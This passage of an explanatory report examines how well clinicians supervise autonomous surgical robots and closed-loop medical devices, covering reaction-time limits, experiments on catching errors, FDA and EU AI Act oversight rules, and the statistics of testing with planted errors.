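| Driver taking over from an automated car | 2.72 seconds | 2.7 mm | 13.6 mm | 54 mm |

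If a nerve is 2 mm from the tool and the surgeon needs 1.1 seconds to react, the surgeon can protect the nerve only if the tool moves slower than about 1.8 mm a second. At 5 mm a second, the tool reaches the nerve in 0.4 seconds, too soon for even someone waiting for a sound to react.

In a real error, the tool would probably travel farther than these distances before stopping. A sound is unmistakable, but a tool drifting off course looks normal at first. The surgeon has to notice the drift, decide that it is an error rather than part of the plan, and then release the pedal. However, a surgeon who knows the next cut passes close to a nerve may be ready to stop.

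In the last few millimetres, only an automatic stop can realistically protect the patient, and it can be no more accurate than the registration. The surgeon's stop control is more useful for slower problems, such as bleeding that obscures the view or a muscle that has slipped into the tool's path. Designers can make that control more useful by slowing the robot near delicate structures or pausing it before each risky cut.

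### Robots that plan and act by themselves

Soft tissue is harder for a robot than bone because it stretches, slides and bleeds, so a plan can be out of date within seconds. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was an important early attempt to deal with this. *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (2022) describes using STAR to join two ends of bowel in live pigs through keyhole incisions. The software generated stitching plans, the operator chose one, and the robot sewed. The developers followed the pigs for a week and found that the robot's stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons.

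They also compared how often someone had to correct the needle's placement, which is at least as informative as whether the bowel leaked. Suppose two robots each join ten bowels, using 20 stitches per bowel, and none leaks. Their leak rates are the same, but the operator corrects two of the first robot's 200 stitches and 60 of the second's.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Joins without a leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
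| Stitches the operator corrected | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of 20 stitches in a row without a correction | 82% | Less than 0.1% |

Both robots have a success rate of 100%, but robot B would almost never finish a join without help. The last row assumes that errors are independent. The number of corrections also doesn't measure the share of errors detected.

A newer system, the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), learned from human demonstrations instead of following a programmed sequence. One part of the software processes the camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as the next step or a correction. Another part turns the instruction into movements. Kim and colleagues' *SRT-H* (2025) describes tests on eight animal gallbladders, outside the body, that the robot had not encountered before. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight without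 human intervention.

The robot made some mistakes but corrected them without operator intervention. A robot that misses its grip and tries again needs less supervision than one that carries on, but some mistakes, such as cutting the wrong duct, can't be reversed. The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The attempts also used organs outside the body, which don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

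The instructions in ordinary language could make a good confirmation step. A surgeon can't approve thousands of small movements, but could easily approve "cut the duct" after checking in the picture that the robot has the right structure. The robot could wait for approval before each irreversible cut and carry out the reversible steps by itself. The surgeon could take as long as necessary to decide, so reaction time would no longer matter for these decisions.

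Researchers are still developing the skills such robots need. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains robots on open-source videos of operations, *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to reduce the training data required, and *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) addresses how to keep track of surgical thread. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

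### Would surgeons catch a robot's mistake?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often surgeons catch errors that researchers planted in a surgical robot's plan or movements, even though surgeons have supervised milling robots for decades.

*Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, reports the closest experiment, which tested the registration check. Volunteers saw X-rays of a spine with the computer's alignment laid over them, and had to accept or reject each alignment, some of which were wrong. Half of the volunteers worked in an office and half in a mock operating theatre, where a robot arm moved as if to insert a needle whenever a volunteer accepted an alignment.

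| | Mock operating theatre | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 70% |
| Average clicks on the interface | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Perceived impact of the decision, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The robot made people take the task more seriously and interact with the images about twice as much, but their decisions were not significantly better. They may have looked at the right evidence without being able to interpret it. Only 18 people took part, and each judged six cases in the main session. They were university volunteers, not surgeons, and had no bone to touch with a probe. Surgeons might do much better. Still, telling people to be careful is unlikely to fix a confirmation step that they get wrong more than a quarter of the time.

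A better display or a second opinion might help the surgeon judge a registration. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) proposes software that predicts whether a registration is good and explains why. The software would help little if the same blurred X-ray misled both it and the registration program. *Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024) examined whether people's eye movements can predict how well they will judge a registration. A system that detected a superficial check could prompt the surgeon to look again before the robot moved.

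Geißler and colleagues planned a test in which surgeons would mill red blocks with the automatic stop off and green blocks with it on, while the researchers manipulated the system to simulate the wrong mode. Their published pilot involved five surgeons and examined only whether the model and the task were realistic enough. They cite a survey in which 70% of surgeons said they had not fully mastered their equipment, so confusion about modes is unlikely to be rare.

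Ordinary usability tests measure whether staff can use an emergency stop, but not whether they would notice that they need it. In *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot*, nurses passed every task that involved the emergency stop, but failed about 9% of the verification tasks and 13% of the tasks that involved revising the surgical plan. The 15 doctors failed about 3% and 7%. Noticing may be harder when the operation is demanding. In a separate experiment on people's failure to see unexpected things during surgery, mental load had a significant effect, but adding computer guidance to the picture did not.

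Researchers could safely measure how often surgeons catch errors by having them operate on artificial bones. In some operations, the researchers would plant an error by shifting the registration by 2 or 5 mm, loading a plan for the wrong implant, or letting the tool drift off course. They would record how many errors the surgeons caught, how far the tool travelled before each catch, and how often the surgeons stopped a robot that was working correctly. With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of 70%, the result would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points. The planted errors would have to be rare, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

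## What regulators require of human oversight and how it is tested

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect people to supervise risky medical devices, but neither sets a minimum rate at which those people must catch errors. Their rules mostly concern whether a person could catch an error, for example, whether the screen shows enough information and whether there is a way to stop the device. Manufacturers test devices with real users before sale, but these tests are too small and too short to show how often people will miss errors after months of use.

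### Closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers machines such as automatic insulin pumps, ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen, and pumps that control blood pressure. It warns that automation can change the user's role from active to passive, which can lead to complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. Skill degradation means that people lose the ability to make and carry out decisions that the device normally handles. Agler adds the opposite risk, that users may distrust the device and reject good recommendations.

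The guidance has advice for each stage of development. The examples below are illustrations for the blood pressure pump, not the FDA's own.

| Stage | What the FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Show the current mode, and how much treatment the device is giving and has given | A graph of the norepinephrine rate beside the pressure |
| Design | Allow for the user's reaction time when choosing a fallback mode | A fixed rate that stays safe until a nurse arrives |
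| Testing | Include scenarios that can reveal complacency and automation bias | A transducer that ends up at the wrong height halfway through a session |
| Training | Let trainees experience automation failures and their own over-reliance | A simulated shift in which the pump follows a false reading |
| Labelling | Describe how the device works, its limits and the user's responsibilities | A statement that the pump can't detect a misplaced transducer |

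The FDA also asks manufacturers to identify where the device departs from ordinary care. For example, a clinician might assess the whole patient before changing a dose, while the device uses a single measurement. Such differences help show what a human supervisor should check.

The most demanding recommendation applies when a label tells the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene. The manufacturer should then submit test results showing that relying on the user is adequate to control the risk. An instruction to "monitor the patient at all times" would not be enough by itself. But the guidance doesn't define "adequate", so a manufacturer and a reviewer could disagree about whether it is enough for users to catch 80% of faults.

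The training advice has weaker support. The FDA expects that experiencing failures in practice sessions can reduce errors, but Lyell and colleagues reported little success from exposing people to automation failures.

FDA guidance is not binding. "Should" means that the agency recommends something, and a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law. But the binding regulations behind the guidance require manufacturers to validate their designs. A company that ignored the guidance would still have to persuade FDA reviewers that its alternative worked, so the guidance probably has more influence than its legal status suggests.

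The FDA defines a closed-loop device as one that adjusts treatment automatically, so a consultative pump, which only suggests a rate and waits for the nurse, arguably falls outside the definition. Its maker would still have to deal with the risk of user errors, but, oddly, the recommendation to prove that user intervention works applies most clearly to the autonomous version.

### Software that a clinician can review

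Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device at all in the United States. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four criteria, which Agler summarises:

- It does not acquire or process medical images or physiological signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
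- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations.

A program that reads a patient's age, kidney function and drug list, then suggests a lower dose and cites the relevant guideline, could qualify for the exemption. But adding an "accept" button to a device doesn't exempt it. The consultative blood pressure pump, for example, could not qualify because it processes a signal from the patient's artery.

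In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these criteria, though the law did not change. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options, and giving a single specific recommendation could make it a regulated device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

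The revision removes a reason to add poor alternatives to a good recommendation. However, a single option may be easier to accept without thinking. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants with only one available action decided fastest.

Evidence suggests that clinicians often don't review a recommendation even when they can. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students usually missed the unsafe medicine when the alerts were wrong, even though they had a drug reference to check. The exemption depends on the software making review possible, whether or not clinicians do it. Because exempt software needs no FDA review before sale, its maker doesn't have to show the agency that the clinician's check works.

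The exemption is still defensible for much of this software. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors in the same experiment, and requiring a full review of every guideline lookup would delay useful tools. The case for the exemption is stronger when a clinician can verify the advice in seconds than when checking it requires reading three papers between patients.

### Surgical robots

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For a moderate-risk (class II) device, the manufacturer usually shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A high-risk (class III) device generally needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a class II device may require it to go through the stricter process. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep a surgeon's approval step in the design, whether or not surgeons catch errors.

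SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper that the current device classes suit devices with fixed functions but not tools that combine hardware with AI. For example, a stapler that senses tissue compression automates part of the surgeon's judgment, even though the surgeon still holds it.

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before selling them. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the 50-page document covers subjects including latency, control of the instruments' motion, clinical data, labelling and training. Latency, the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's, matters for supervision because it adds to the surgeon's reaction time. A tool moving at 5 mm a second travels another millimetre during an extra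 0.2 seconds of delay.

Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains that the FDA's draft guidance covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Medmarc, an insurer, says this appears to be the FDA device centre's first formal guidance on surgical robots, which American surgeons have used since 1992.

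However, a robot that mills bone by itself while the surgeon watches is both supervised and autonomous, so it could fall on either side of this boundary. Advice on supervision would also be most useful for this kind of robot.

The comments on the draft were mostly about other matters. Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Targeted News Service reports that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, wants the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, and that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association made a similar request and also wants the FDA to clarify what it expects on training. Of these points, training is the most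 relevant to how well surgeons supervise.

The FDA held a separate public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a forum for manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to share their experiences and views. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations, benefits, risks and future policy. By then the agency had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

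A workshop does not create requirements, so manufacturers of autonomous surgical robots still have no guidance written for them. They may need it soon. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for these robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

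Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so an autonomous device can comply if someone can supervise it effectively. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but no equivalent rule applies to medical devices.

An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. But the Act's definition of AI probably excludes simple controllers that follow fixed rules. A blood pressure pump with a machine-learning algorithm could therefore have to meet Article 14, while one with the PID controller described earlier would not. The nurse would find it equally hard to notice a misplaced transducer with either pump.

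These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028.

Training and reminders have done little to reduce automation bias in experiments, so making users aware of the bias is a weak remedy. The awareness requirement in Article 14 would achieve almost nothing if a manufacturer could meet it by adding a warning to the manual. The broader requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is more promising, but its value will depend on whether assessors ask for evidence from tests with users.

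To meet the requirement for a safe stop, a norepinephrine pump would have to switch to a fixed rate or hand control to the nurse rather than cut off the drug.

### Inside a human-factors validation study

Before selling a device, a manufacturer can run a human-factors validation study to find out whether the intended users can operate it safely. The FDA has general guidance on these studies, which the closed-loop guidance tells manufacturers to follow. For the autonomous blood pressure pump, a study might work like this:

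1. **Choose the tasks.** The team lists every step in using the pump and the harm that a mistake could cause. Critical tasks are those where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as setting the target, positioning the transducer and taking over after a fault.
2. **Recruit users.** The participants should resemble the people who will use the pump. The general guidance suggests at least 15 from each distinct group, so a pump for nurses and doctors would need 30.
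3. **Train them.** They receive the same training as real users, followed by a gap in which they can forget some of it.
4. **Simulate use.** Each participant works in a mock intensive care room with alarms and other tasks. The real pump can be connected to a computer model of a patient, whose blood pressure responds to the drug. At some point, the team plants a fault.
5. **Observe.** The team records errors, near misses and difficulties without helping.
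6. **Find the causes.** Afterwards, the team interviews the participants. A nurse who missed the transducer may not have seen the bed move, or may have seen it and assumed that the pump would compensate. Better training might correct the wrong assumption, but would do less for a nurse who never saw the movement.
7. **Fix or justify.** The manufacturer changes the design and tests it again, or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

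The tests have no standard pass mark, because the analysis is mainly about why errors happen. A serious error by one of 15 participants can justify a design change if the design obviously caused it, even if the other 14 made no errors.

The FDA has been working on separate guidance about which human-factors information to include in a submission. MedTech Dive reported that the agency listed this guidance in its 2026 priorities among the documents it would finalise only if resources allowed.

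### What 15 users can show

A test with 15 people is likely to expose a common problem, but it can't show that an error is rare. If 20% of nurses would misread a button, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%.

Suppose all 15 nurses catch the planted fault. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)¹⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

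m = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

Even if all 15 nurses in a test catch the fault, nurses in general could still miss almost one fault in five. If one of the 15 misses it, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 28%.

| True miss rate | Chance that all 15 users catch the fault |
|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 18% | 5% |

The manufacturer would need to test about 60 users without a miss to bring the upper bound down to 5%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%. That would be expensive for a single fault, and a pump can have dozens of faults.

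The bound also applies only to people behaving as they did in the test, and testing more users would not change that. Test participants know that someone is watching and probably suspect that something will go wrong. Evans and colleagues, for example, found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a study session than in their normal work.

A session of an hour or two can show some complacency, which appeared after about 20 minutes in the cockpit experiments, but not how nurses behave after months with a pump that is nearly always right. Suppose a consultative pump makes a suggestion every 15 minutes and one in 1,000 is faulty. A nurse working 12-hour shifts sees 48 suggestions per shift and meets a fault about once every 21 shifts, or every seven weeks at three shifts a week. Reproducing that experience would take about 250 hours per nurse, so the team has to plant the fault within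 the first hour or two, when the nurse has had little reason to stop checking the suggestions.

The FDA partly recognises this problem in its closed-loop guidance, which notes that automation-related errors may be unpredictable and suggests testing in real clinical use where simulation is not enough. The guidance also recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. But real faults are rare, and researchers can't let a planted one reach a patient. The guidance also suggests surveying users after the test to detect complacency, although people may not know they have become complacent.

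A cheaper option would be to test people who have already used the pump, or a similar one, for six months. If 28 of 30 new users caught a planted fault but only 18 of 30 experienced users did, the manufacturer would have good reason to suspect that vigilance declines with use. The experienced users would still know they were being tested, so the real decline could be larger.

### Measuring oversight after sale

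Only hospitals that use a device for months can observe how people supervise it in ordinary work. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervene. It intends the logs mainly for finding the causes of failures, but they could also help measure how clinicians supervise the device.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
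|---|---|---|
| Override log | Whether users accept more suggestions over time | The device may have improved, or users may have stopped checking |
| Time per approval | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the screen | A slow approval may only mean that the nurse was busy |
| Planted errors | The detection rate | Tests could differ from real faults |
| Patient outcomes | Whether missed errors cause harm | Many other things affect outcomes |

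The first two measures take little work to gather because the device can collect them automatically. If the share of approvals made within one second rose from 10% to 60% over six months, that would be a warning sign but not proof, because a nurse who has just examined the patient may need only a second to recognise a sensible rate.

A hospital could also review suggestions that nurses accepted. A random sample would be inefficient, because if one in 1,000 is faulty, reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 to find ten. It would be better to search the records for suspicious cases, such as those where a later cuff reading differed from the arterial pressure by more than 10 mmHg. This would still miss faults in patients who never had a cuff reading.

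Of these measures, only planted errors give the detection rate directly. If 40 nurses each encountered five planted errors in a year and caught 70% overall, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if a few nurses accounted for most of the misses. Repeating the tests each year could reveal a large decline, but not a fall of two or three points.

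No published programme seems to do this routinely with a working medical device. The closest model is in airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. In British breast screening's PERFORMS scheme, radiologists regularly read sets of mammograms with known results. This measures their skill, but it can't show how carefully they read in routine work, because they know they are being tested.

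The FDA is considering how to monitor AI devices after sale. It has requested comments on practical ways to measure their real-world performance, due by 1 December 2025 (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices also covers monitoring after sale (Arnold & Porter). The agency aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

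RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers, in their comments, urged the FDA to rely on existing quality management rules instead of creating a new system of oversight. Those rules already require companies to investigate complaints and correct problems, and a second set could duplicate much of that work. But complaints can't reveal a faulty suggestion that nobody noticed. A company could use its existing quality system to measure how often users notice faulty suggestions, so the industry's position is compatible with better monitoring, provided that the FDA asks for it.

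### Cost, privacy and patient risk

Most of the work in testing with planted errors is preparation. If each test took a nurse two minutes, 200 tests would take less than seven hours a year. Designing realistic errors, and making sure the device can never deliver one, would take much longer. A manufacturer could do this work for many hospitals at once, whereas a small hospital would struggle to do it alone.

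Approval logs raise privacy concerns for staff as well as patients, because they record how quickly each nurse worked and which errors the nurse missed. If managers use the logs to discipline people, nurses may learn to wait five seconds before pressing "accept", which would make the logs look better without improving the check. Reporting results only for a whole unit would reduce this incentive. The hospital would then be less able to help a nurse who misses far more errors than the others, but getting accurate data may matter more.

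The risk to patients is the strongest objection to planted errors. Even if the pump blocks the false rate, the test distracts the nurse and delays the correct treatment. A bug in the blocking software could deliver the false rate to a patient. Hospitals could limit tests to stable patients and cancel a test as soon as the patient's blood pressure changed. However, hospitals would then learn little about how well nurses check in emergencies, when they have the least time.

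Not measuring how often staff catch errors also puts patients at risk. If nurses catch only 20% of a pump's faulty suggestions and the hospital assumes they catch 90%, eight times as many errors reach patients as the hospital expects. For a device that can seriously injure someone, a small number of carefully controlled tests seems easier to justify than relying on an unmeasured check. For software that suggests vaccination reminders, reviewing the logs would probably be enough.
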